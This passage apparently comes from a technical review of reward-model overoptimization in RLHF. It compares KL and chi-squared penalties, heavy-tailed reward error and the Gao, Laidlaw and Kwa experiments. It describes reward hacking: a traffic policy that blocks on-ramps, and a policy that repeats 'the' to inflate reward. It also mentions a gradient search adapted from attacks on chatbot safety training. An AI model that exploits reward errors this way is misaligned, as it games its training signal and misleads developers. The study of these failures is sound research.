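| 1,000 | 10⁷ | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁹ | 0.020 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 10¹³ | 0.0003 | 100 million |

A limit on the chi-squared divergence also limits the average error. The change in average error is the base policy's average of (π/π₀ − 1) · (X − E_π₀[X]). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Writing σ_X for the standard deviation of the error under the base policy,

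E_π[X] − E_π₀[X] ≤ σ_X · √χ²(π ‖ π₀).

The derivation does not assume independence, but it requires the error to have finite variance. The tail x^(−3) meets this condition, but the heavier tail x^(−1.5) does not. With the heavier tail, the chi-squared divergence needed to raise the average by about 30 falls from 0.1 at t = 1,000,000 to 0.001 at t = 10¹⁰, so the failure returns. Kwa has noted that models of financial returns often have infinite variance, so the condition matters in practice for an agent that trades.

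| Quantity the developer limits | Condition on the error under the base policy | Effect on the average error |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence D | Light upper tail | Rises by at most σ_X√(2D) if the error is normal |
| Chi-squared divergence χ² | Finite variance | Rises by at most σ_X√χ² |
| Largest probability ratio k | Finite mean | Average size grows at most k-fold |

A chi-squared penalty also ensures that the training objective has a maximum when the reward is heavy-tailed, which it would otherwise lack. For the objective E[U] − β · χ², the best policy multiplies each text's probability by 1 + (U − E_π₀[U])/(2β), as long as that factor is never negative. Expected V then rises by Cov(U, V)/(2β). This is positive whenever proxy and true utility are positively correlated under the base policy, however heavy the error's tail, provided its variance is finite.

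In the worked example with exponential V and power-law error, β = 0.75 raises average V from 1 to 1.67 and average error from 1.5 to 2. At smaller β, the formula would assign negative probabilities to low-reward texts, so the optimal policy drops them. It keeps only texts above a cut-off that rises as β falls, and weights each by how far its reward exceeds the cut-off. The 2023 theorem applies to such a policy, and average V returns to 1 as β goes to zero. A chi-squared penalty of fixed strength therefore prevents unlimited growth in reward, but its strength still determines how much V improves.

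### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, turned the chi-squared bound into a guarantee about true utility. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 on the states and actions that a base policy visits. They say that reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than the base policy's. In the present notation, with ΔU and ΔV for the changes in average proxy reward and true utility, their Theorem 5.1 states that

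ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · ( ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

The proof rescales U and V to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The difference between rescaled U and r times rescaled V then has variance 1 − r². By Cauchy–Schwarz, its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. A developer could estimate r from ordinary behaviour, without studying extreme rewards, and then maximize the proxy reward minus σ_U · √((1 − r²) · χ²).

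The theorem guarantees improvement only under mild optimization. If r = 0.9 and U and V are jointly normal, a policy that keeps the top 10% of texts by proxy reward has a chi-squared divergence of 9. The theorem then guarantees that V rises by at least 0.50 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 1.58. For the top 1%, the bound is negative, so it guarantees no gain, although V rises by 2.4 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are problems in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

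Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence compares occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that each policy reaches. RLHF instead penalizes differences between the policies' action probabilities in each state. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they can differ greatly for an agent that acts over many steps, because a small change in its actions may lead it to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a broad family of divergences on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in true reward. Kwa and colleagues add that a KL penalty remains vulnerable to heavy-tailed reward error even when it is applied to occupancy measures.

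The experiments covered a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, insulin dosing for simulated diabetes patients, a small grid world and RLHF. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. The unpenalized policy learned to block the on-ramps so that cars on the highway could drive faster. For RLHF, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength.

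| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
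| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions raised the true reward in all four environments where the two differ, for both KL and chi-squared. Chi-squared did better than KL in all four when applied to occupancy, but in only two of the five environments when applied to actions. In RLHF, its advantage of 0.13 was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 between KL runs. These occupancy results compare states and actions together, and when Laidlaw and colleagues compared states alone, KL did better in the traffic and pandemic simulators.

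They also report that the chi-squared penalty worked over a wider range of strengths. This matters because a developer without access to the true reward cannot use a table like this to pick the best strength. They chose the environments as cases of reward hacking, not for the tails of the errors, so the results are weak evidence about heavy-tailed error.

### Too little data instead of heavy tails

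Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also argue for a chi-squared penalty, but their rewards are bounded. The reward error in their setting comes from a fixed set of human preferences that doesn't cover every answer. Again using a change of distribution, they prove that the reward model's average error on a new policy's answers is at most roughly its error on the base policy's answers times √(1 + χ²). A small chi-squared divergence therefore indicates that the policy is still writing answers the data are informative about.

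χPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats β · log(π/π₀) as an implicit reward. χPO uses β · (π/π₀ + log(π/π₀)) instead, which amounts to penalizing chi-squared and KL divergence together. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under π₀, while the combined penalty limits the ratio to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

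In one example, the base policy gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives an excellent answer, worth 1, 0.5% of the time and a bad answer, worth 0, another 0.5% of the time. Its other answers are also worth 0. With 100 preference pairs, there is about a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. A learned reward may then assign 1 to the bad answer and 0 to the excellent one.

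| Policy | Decent answer | Bad answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

Under the KL penalty, the policy can rely on a reward that the data never supported and end up worse than the base policy. A larger β helps. At β = 0.22, the KL policy has an average true reward of 0.42 because the bad answer gets little probability. Huang and colleagues show that as the data set grows, DPO with its best β approaches the decent answer's value far more slowly than χPO with its best β.

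Bounding the reward therefore prevents the failure with unlimited reward but not ordinary overoptimization. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for χPO does not extend to heavy tails, since their bound contains a factor of e^(2R). For rewards spanning 10 points, that factor is about 500 million.

### The cost of a stricter penalty

Kwa welcomed Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem as a case where chi-squared regularization works and KL regularization does not, but he thought it restrictive in practice because a policy close to the base policy in chi-squared divergence cannot make any outcome exponentially more likely. He therefore expected the method to help only where the base policy is already capable.

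Suppose a developer limits the chi-squared divergence from the base policy to 100. If the base policy solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, training can raise the success rate to 100%, which takes a divergence of 99. If the base policy solves it once in a million attempts, the same limit allows a success rate of only about 1%. Raising that rate to 50% would take a chi-squared divergence of 250,000, but only 6.2 nats of KL divergence. Neither measure depends on whether the text that becomes more likely is a correct solution or a trick that fools the reward model.

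Long answers add to the difficulty. KL divergence adds up across tokens, but 1 + χ² multiplies when the tokens are independent. If each of 500 tokens contributes a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, the whole answer has a chi-squared divergence of about 40 billion, whereas its KL divergence is at most 24.4 nats. A chi-squared limit of 100 on whole answers would rule out that policy, even though it changes each token's distribution only slightly.

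## Reward-model tails and measured overoptimization

Heavy tails are one reason to use a stricter penalty despite its drawbacks, so it matters whether real reward models have them. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The OpenAssistant project derived the smaller one from Pythia 1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, came from researchers at Berkeley.

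### Rewards of sampled texts

Kwa and colleagues first drew 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens and scored them with both reward models. They then had Meta's Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each beginning with five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

| Reward model | Texts | Distribution of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Approximately normal |
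| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random sequences | Slight right skew, heavier tail than normal, light or heavy tail possible |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 sequences by Llama | Left skew, approximately normal, no sign of a heavy tail |

They judged the tails partly from Q–Q plots, which plot the sorted rewards against the values expected from a reference distribution. The points form a straight line if the two distributions have the same shape. When the reference is exponential, the plot bends downwards for a lighter tail and steepens for a heavy one. The plot of Starling's rewards for Llama's texts bent downwards. For the random sequences, the points were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail, though one outlier suggested a heavy one.

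They also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k largest values by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail x^(−a), the estimate settles near 1/a, which is 0.33 for x^(−3). For a light tail, it keeps falling as k gets smaller. On Llama's texts, the estimate never settled. On the random sequences, it stayed near 0.20 over part of the plot, which would correspond to x^(−5), and fluctuated over the rest.

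A value near 0.20 is weak evidence for either kind of tail. With 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the estimate from the k largest values is about 0.24 at k = 1,000, 0.15 at k = 100 and 0.11 at k = 10. A power law with exponent 5 gives 0.20 at every k, but the standard error is 0.02 at k = 100 and 0.06 at k = 10. The estimate also depends on where the reward's zero lies. Adding 5 to every exponential draw lowers the estimate at k = 100 from 0.15 to 0.09, although the shift doesn't change how the reward ranks texts.

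Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the sample from Llama, because a chat model is a more reasonable base policy than random tokens. That sample contains only about 16,000 texts, so it can easily miss kinds of text that Llama rarely writes. If one answer in 100,000 had a reward drawn from a power law and all the others had normally distributed rewards, the overall distribution would be heavy-tailed, but a sample of 16,000 answers would have an 85% chance of containing none of the power-law ones. The texts were also continuations of random tokens, whereas an RLHF policy answers users' requests.

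Zhang and colleagues later examined a half-billion-parameter reward model they had trained themselves, and its scores also looked close to normal.

### Searching for extreme texts

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-reward texts directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient. This is a faster version of a method for finding strings that get chatbots to ignore their safety training. It repeatedly replaces tokens in a sequence, using the model's gradients to pick promising replacements. They ran it for 1,000 iterations on sequences of 133 tokens.

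The best text it found had a reward of 2.2377. The logarithm of its probability under Llama was −1,339.70, which is a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². Kwa and colleagues then considered a policy that writes this text in 1% of its answers and otherwise behaves like Llama. With α = 0.01 and q for the text's probability under Llama, its KL divergence is approximately

α · log(α/q) = 0.01 × (−4.61 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats.

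The published formula has a minus sign before 1,339.70, which would give −13.44, but a KL divergence cannot be negative. The stated result of 13.35 is correct, because the logarithm of q is negative and subtracting it adds 1,339.70.

The reward calculation has a similar error. Kwa and colleagues print the gain as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019, but state a result of 0.02571. That result follows if the average reward of Llama's texts is −0.3329, which makes the difference 2.2377 + 0.3329. With the signs corrected, the policy gains about 0.026 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

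At this rate, raising average reward by one unit would take about 520 nats of KL divergence, compared with about 0.01 nats for the power-law policy at t = 1,000 in the running example. If Llama's rewards were normal, a policy that kept only the best one in 630,000 answers would also have a divergence of 13.35 nats, but it would raise average reward by almost five standard deviations.

However, the calculation uses the probability of one exact string. In the theorem, q is the total probability of all texts with a reward above t, which can be far higher. Nearly any specific 133-token text is extremely improbable, even an ordinary one. The size of the reward is therefore better evidence about the tail than the string's probability. A directed search found no reward more than 2.57 above the average for Llama's texts, whereas a heavy tail would need rewards far outside the usual range. Kwa and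 colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find such rewards, since there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

### Proxy reward and error can have different tails

The samples and the search measure the proxy reward U. Measuring the error X would require the true utility V of each text, which nobody had. The distribution of U is enough to test whether Theorem 3 applies, but not whether Theorem 4 does, because Theorem 4 also has conditions on X and V.

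Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed U as strong evidence that the error is light-tailed too. They note one exception, which they consider unlikely in practice. X and V can both be heavy-tailed while their sum is not, if very large errors coincide with very low true utility. For example, a disastrous answer with an average score has a large positive error but doesn't stand out in a plot of U. The tails can't cancel this way if X and V are independent, because large errors would then also fall on ordinary answers and push their scores into the tail of U.

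### The gold-reward experiments of 2022

Any explanation of overoptimization has to fit the experiments that Gao and colleagues reported in October 2022, when reward models were much smaller than today's. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 family throughout. The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most policies had 1.2 billion parameters and had already been trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions.

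Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained the proxies on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest as a test set. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold score to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

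They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n sampling and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10.0 nats for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the divergence, the average gold score followed

- d · (α − β·d) for best-of-n
- d · (α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

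where α and β are positive constants that they fitted separately for each method and reward model. In both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, which is four times the KL divergence. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at e times the d of its peak, or about 7.4 times the divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results accurately up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small divergences. They kept it because the alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse.

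The constants changed smoothly with proxy size, and β was smaller for larger proxies, so the gold score declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization than the smaller policy. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

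These curves average over many prompts, and single prompts are much noisier. One prompt was the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

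Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how strongly reinforcement learning and best-of-n optimize, because reinforcement learning uses far more of it. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty. In a separate experiment with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and proxy, they varied the strength of the penalty. The gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. A penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

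The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. If the error were independent and normal, ranking texts more closely by proxy reward should also raise true utility, because a fixed share of the extra proxy reward would be true utility. But as far as they could measure, all the extra reward was error. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

PPO also implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the initial policy. This implicit penalty appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues did not know why.

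### Predicted and measured curves

With independent normal V and X, the best policy at a KL divergence of D nats raises the average proxy reward U by √(2D) standard deviations and the average true utility V by ρ√(2D) of its own standard deviations, where ρ is the correlation between U and V. For ρ = 0.8 and 8 nats, the gains are 4 and 3.2. Best-of-n sampling comes close to the best policy. The expected best of n normal draws, divided by d = √D, is 1.30 for n = 10, 1.33 for n = 1,000 and 1.35 for n = 60,000, compared with √2 = 1.41 for the best policy. The gold score should therefore rise almost linearly with d, without any decline.

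The measured gold scores declined, so independent normal error can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues drew the same conclusion, saying that either the noise violates the assumptions behind the straight line or other kinds of Goodhart effect are at work.

Independent heavy-tailed error produces a decline, but its shape differs from the fitted curves. The next table compares the straight line, the earlier worked example with exponential V and power-law error, and both fitted formulas. The worked example uses threshold selection, which is close to best-of-n. To make the shapes comparable, all gains are multiples of the gain at 4.6 nats, where the worked example peaks, and the constants in the fitted formulas are chosen so that they peak there too.

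| KL divergence (nats) | Independent normal error | Independent power-law error | Fitted best-of-n curve | Fitted reinforcement-learning curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 4.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.3 | 1.17 | 0.59 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 8.8 | 1.38 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 11.7 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 2.32 | 0.0003 | −0.76 | 0.36 |

With independent power-law error, true utility falls steeply after the peak and then levels off just above the base policy, whereas the fitted curves fall slowly at first and then keep falling through zero. This difference in shape is only suggestive, because another heavy-tailed distribution could give a gentler decline, and averaging over prompts with different peaks would smooth a steep one.

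A gold score below the base policy's would be stronger evidence against independence. When error is independent of V, selecting for higher proxy reward never lowers average V. This also holds for best-of-n sampling, which gives a text more weight the higher its proxy reward, so a best-of-n curve that fell below the base policy's score would rule out independence.

Gao and colleagues describe a decline after the peak but don't mention an average best-of-n score below the initial policy's. Their fitted curve falls to the initial policy's score within 60,000 samples only if it peaks at 2.5 nats or earlier, which corresponds to n of about 32. They write that the β term leads to an unbounded loss of utility in the limit of optimization, but this extrapolates a formula they had tested only up to 10 nats for best-of-n.

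In the unpenalized RLHF runs by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, the score fell below its starting value. This fits dependent error but doesn't prove it. Reinforcement learning does more than reweight texts by their reward, so side effects of training can also lower a policy's quality.

### Explanations for the mismatch

Kwa and colleagues noted that their results seem to conflict with the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured. Open reward models look light-tailed, and under Theorem 4, utility can grow without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, yet Gao and colleagues saw a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the best explanation is that error depends on true utility. A policy that seeks high-error texts may activate features in the reward model that people dislike. They suggest building reward models whose errors are independent of human preferences, so that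 a text with a large error is no worse than others.

Harald Cramér proved that if the sum of two independent variables is exactly normal, both variables are normal, which supports this explanation. If a proxy reward were exactly normal and had independent error, it would therefore give the straight line, with no decline at any n. Real rewards are only approximately normal, and small deviations could matter at very large n. But best-of-n with n = 1,000 depends mostly on texts that occur about once in 1,000 samples, which a sample of 16,000 covers reasonably well.

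Gao and colleagues had reached a similar view, attributing the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal on texts unlike its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may overrate answers that are far too long. Its error on such answers grows as their quality falls, so error and true utility depend on each other. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between proxy and gold scores before the peak to regressional Goodhart.

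Their formula suggests that developers could reduce the loss by dividing the optimization into k equal stages in d and training a new reward model on fresh judgements before each stage. If α and β stay the same and the stage distances add up to d, the final gold score is higher by β·d·log k. This reduces the loss from the β term but leaves the regressional part unchanged. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for very short stages.

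Kwa and colleagues mention two other possible explanations in a footnote. Better search methods might find heavy tails in the open reward models. Or OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy-tailed error even though the open ones do not, in which case Kwa and colleagues think Theorem 1 would explain the measurements directly.

The second possibility fits poorly with Gao and colleagues' proxy scores. Under best-of-n sampling, the average proxy score grew slightly less than proportionally to d. Between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000, d grows by a factor of 1.3. The expected best draw, measured from the mean, grows by the same factor for a normal distribution, by 1.6 for an exponential distribution, and by 4.3 for the power law with tail x^(−3). A proxy reward with a tail like that power law would have produced a curve that bent sharply upwards. So OpenAI's proxies also looked light-tailed over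 the range that best-of-n explored, which would make the error light-tailed too if it is independent.

Theorem 1 would in any case not explain well why the gold score rises and then falls as the divergence grows, since it proves that some policies get a high reward at almost no divergence and does not predict that pattern. The 2023 theorem about threshold selection fits better because it allows an initial gain before the return to the base level.

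### Later scaling studies

A similar rise and fall occurs with methods such as DPO, which don't use an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of answers as the stand-in for true utility. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning matched the resulting win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. There are no reward-model scores to sample, so the result can't show whether heavy tails matter.

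Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the peak gold score depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for this. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested each on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers per prompt.

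Their theory treats answers as having independent, normally distributed gold rewards with standard deviation σ. A policy that knows M comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most K nats can gain at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the same square-root limit that holds for any normal V. The part with M arises because a policy has no information about answers that never appeared in a comparison, so it can only pick the best of those that did.

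In the experiments, the peak gold gain closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variance across ten training-set sizes. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 99.0%, but a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The pattern also held with larger proxies, with noisy labels, and when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which is optimal under a KL penalty.

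The fit shows that limited preference data can account for how high the gold score gets without any heavy tail, but it does not account for the decline after the peak. In the theory, the ideal proxy for an answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and optimizing that proxy harder can't lower the average gold reward. Optimizing a trained reward model harder can. Aouad and colleagues did not measure tails or train policies, and they leave policy training and other reward distributions to future work.

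### Training on heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train one Pythia 1B policy on a proxy reward with a heavy-tailed error that they had built themselves. A reward model derived from the same language model served as true utility, and the error added to it depended on how many times the word "the" appeared in the answer. The training software adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Answers could have up to 256 tokens, and the rewards had no cap.

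Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later, its answers contained "the" a very large number of times, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. Since an answer has at most 256 tokens, the error must have grown extremely steeply with the number of occurrences. Each additional "the" raised the reward, so training could move towards the extreme texts in small steps.

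The run shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can exploit a heavy-tailed error despite a KL target. It is weaker evidence for the failure in Corollary 1, where the KL divergence goes to zero and true utility stays at the base policy's level. Kwa and colleagues report sample answers and the size of the proxy reward, but no curve for true utility and no final divergence. If the target of 0.5 applies to each token, as in their definition of the penalty, it allows 128 nats over a full-length answer, enough for a normally distributed V to rise by up to 16 standard deviations. They also note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would prevent it.

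Zhang and colleagues ran larger tests. In their experiments with stretched rewards and with an attacked reward model, the gold score collapsed under a KL penalty. They repeated the training with penalties based on the Rényi divergence, which for an order a above 1 is

D_a(π ‖ π₀) = log( E_π₀[(π/π₀)^a] ) / (a − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order a becomes the KL divergence as a approaches 1, and equals log(1 + χ²) at a = 2. Higher orders penalize large probability ratios more. The running example's policy at t = 1,000,000 has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 18.

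With stretched rewards and Rényi orders from 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then levelled off. It followed the same pattern with the attacked reward model at orders 2 and 4, and the rewards had a thinner upper tail than under the KL penalty. However, Zhang and colleagues fixed β at 1 for every order. The Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the same β is a stronger penalty at a higher order. Part of the improvement may come from this stronger regularization, which a KL penalty with a larger β could also have provided.

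Zhang and colleagues' stretched rewards also differ from the error in the theorems. Because the stretching preserves the ranking of answers, best-of-n sampling would choose the same answers with or without it. Any additional collapse must come from how reinforcement learning and the penalty respond to the size of the rewards. To measure the heavier tails, they report the average of e^(tr) over the rewards r, which rose from 1.8 to 5.8 million at t = −0.4. Very low rewards dominate this average when t is negative, so it describes the lower tail. Their Q–Q plots cover both tails.

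Zhang and colleagues also added random noise from a heavy-tailed Weibull distribution to the reward. This noise looks closer to the independent error in the theorems, but they show results only for Rényi penalties of order 2 and above, with no KL run for comparison. They also state that the noise leaves each answer's average reward unchanged. If they drew new noise each time they scored an answer, no answer was reliably overrated, and a policy could not raise its expected reward by seeking out errors.

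Two searches of arXiv for later work found no study that measured the tail of the error X itself or used the theorems to predict an overoptimization curve. The searches did not cover forums, journals or the wider web, so such a study may exist.

The gold-reward design would make the measurement possible. Aouad and colleagues scored about a million test answers, 8,192 for each prompt, with both the gold model and the proxies. The difference between the two scores would give each answer's error and show how it changes with the gold score. The result would depend on the common scale chosen for the scores, because training on comparisons doesn't fix the units of true utility. The measurement would also extend only to texts that the base policy writes about once in 8,192 attempts.

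## What changed between the forum posts and the published paper

Thomas and Kwa reported no experiments in 2023. Evidence about real reward models first appeared in the arXiv version of July 2024, where Kwa and colleagues described their reward samples and their search for extreme texts. In November 2024 they added the training run with a heavy-tailed error, in a version that closely matches the text in the NeurIPS proceedings. By then a KL penalty had replaced threshold selection as the main model of optimization, and much of the posts' practical advice was gone.

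| | 2023 posts | May 2024 posts | arXiv, July 2024 | arXiv, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of optimization | Threshold selection | KL penalty | KL penalty, with threshold selection in an appendix | KL penalty, with threshold selection in the main text |
| Independence of error and true utility | Assumed for failure and success | Needed only for success | Needed for success, and for failure under threshold selection | As in July |
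| Theorems | One on failure, one on success | Four new ones | The four from May and the two from 2023 | The same six in a new order, with an extra condition in Theorem 4 |
| Experiments | None | A remark about two reward models | Reward samples and a search for extreme texts | Also a best-of-N simulation and a PPO run |
| Remedies | Evaluators with light-tailed errors, or milder selection | A cap on probability ratios, or a bounded reward | A light-tailed or bounded reward | As in July, with a warning about clipping |
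| Works cited | Mostly online essays, plus two papers and a textbook | Papers on RLHF and on heavy tails, plus quantilizers | 17 works, no forum posts | 20 works, no forum posts |

### What the 2024 theorems gave up

When Kwa introduced the KL penalty, he called the independence assumption the weakest part of the earlier argument. The new failure result does not assume independence, but it requires true utility V to be light-tailed, which the 2023 theorem did not.

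In the main example of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the 2023 theorem covers a heavy-tailed V with a tail like e^(−v^0.8). Corollary 1 doesn't cover the same V, because Theorem 1 now applies to true utility as well as to the proxy. A policy could raise average V by 10 at a KL divergence of 0.63 nats by favouring texts with V above a million, or at 0.1 nats by favouring texts with V above ten billion. A small divergence therefore no longer rules out a large gain in V.

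The conclusion also changed, from one about the average V of all texts that pass a threshold to one about the existence of certain policies. The paper's title makes a broader claim, that KL regularization "does not mitigate heavy-tailed reward misspecification".

In the comments under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the reader who asked about heavy-tailed utility expected both error and utility to be extremely heavy-tailed, to about the same degree. If he is right, neither failure result applies, because both assume that V has a much lighter tail than the error. Kwa and colleagues touch on this only in a parenthesis in their introduction, which describes the V of their low-divergence policies as "undetermined".

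### What the paper took over

The proof that heavy-tailed error defeats threshold selection moved into the paper almost word for word, with the same four regions, slowly growing function h(t) and textbook lemmas. It reads like a forum post, with a reference to "fiddly bounds" in the appendix, a step left to the reader as an exercise and a description of the four cases as getting "monotonically trickier". In the July version, a footnote still referred to diagrams in "the previous post TODO", an unfinished cross-reference. The November version still has the footnote's number in the table but no longer has the footnote.

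The May 2024 theorems and the list of three situations in which Kwa still expected failure also changed little. The misplaced plus sign before the KL divergence in that list was already in the forum post.

The May post illustrated Theorem 1 with an animation of a Student t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. According to its caption, raising the probability of exceeding t only to 1/t would make the mean converge to about 1. The paper's caption omits "about". The correct value is 1.5, because values above a high t average 1.5t in that distribution. The error doesn't affect the proof.

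Two other changes in wording matter more. On the forum, Kwa wrote that he thought expected V would go to 0 in his counterexample, where only texts of middling quality have errors. The paper's footnote states this as fact, but the limit is 1. The abstract of the May post said that the error had to be light-tailed and independent of V for optimization to succeed, while the paper's abstract mentions only the light tail. The printed Theorem 4 also omits independence, so someone who reads only the abstract and the theorems would conclude that a light tail is enough, although the introduction states both conditions.

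### What the paper added

Kwa and colleagues wrote the paper for readers who know reinforcement learning. They open with the role of KL limits in earlier algorithms, and they formally define the setting of Theorem 3 before matching each of its properties to language models.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" also concludes, as the posts did not, that one must look beyond the KL objective to explain why RLHF currently works. Its argument is that a KL penalty guarantees good outcomes only if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and real errors are probably not independent. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the penalty contributes little. If the error is light-tailed, as the paper suggests it is in current reward models, the bound behind Theorem 2 also limits how far the average error can rise at a given KL divergence, whether or not the error depends on true utility.

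The paper replaced a brief remark with measurements. In May, Kwa wrote that he and his collaborators had looked at reward models of about 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and found no reward above 100, which he considered consistent with light tails. That is very weak evidence, because a sample of 30,000 draws from the power law with tail x^(−3) would also contain no value above 100 in 97% of cases. The paper's plots and directed search are a much better test. The smaller model in the paper has 1.4 billion parameters, so at least one of the two models evidently changed.

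In their ICML 2024 abstract, Kwa and colleagues wrote that they had measured "open-source reward models". The arXiv and NeurIPS abstracts have only "reward models". The earlier wording was more accurate, since both models were open and outsiders can't sample rewards from the large developers' private models.

The discussion of Gao and colleagues' overoptimization results is also new in July. The 2023 posts had cited those results mainly for the proof about normal distributions. Once the authors had found light-tailed rewards themselves, they needed to discuss the decline that Gao and colleagues had measured.

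### What the paper left out

In May 2024, Kwa named a specific alternative to the KL penalty, a cap on how much likelier any action may become. In the July version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote only that other regularization schemes might work, and the November version has the same sentence. Neither version mentions the cap or Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which Kwa had discussed as related work. Developers who read only the paper will learn about changing the reward, but not about specific alternatives to the KL penalty.

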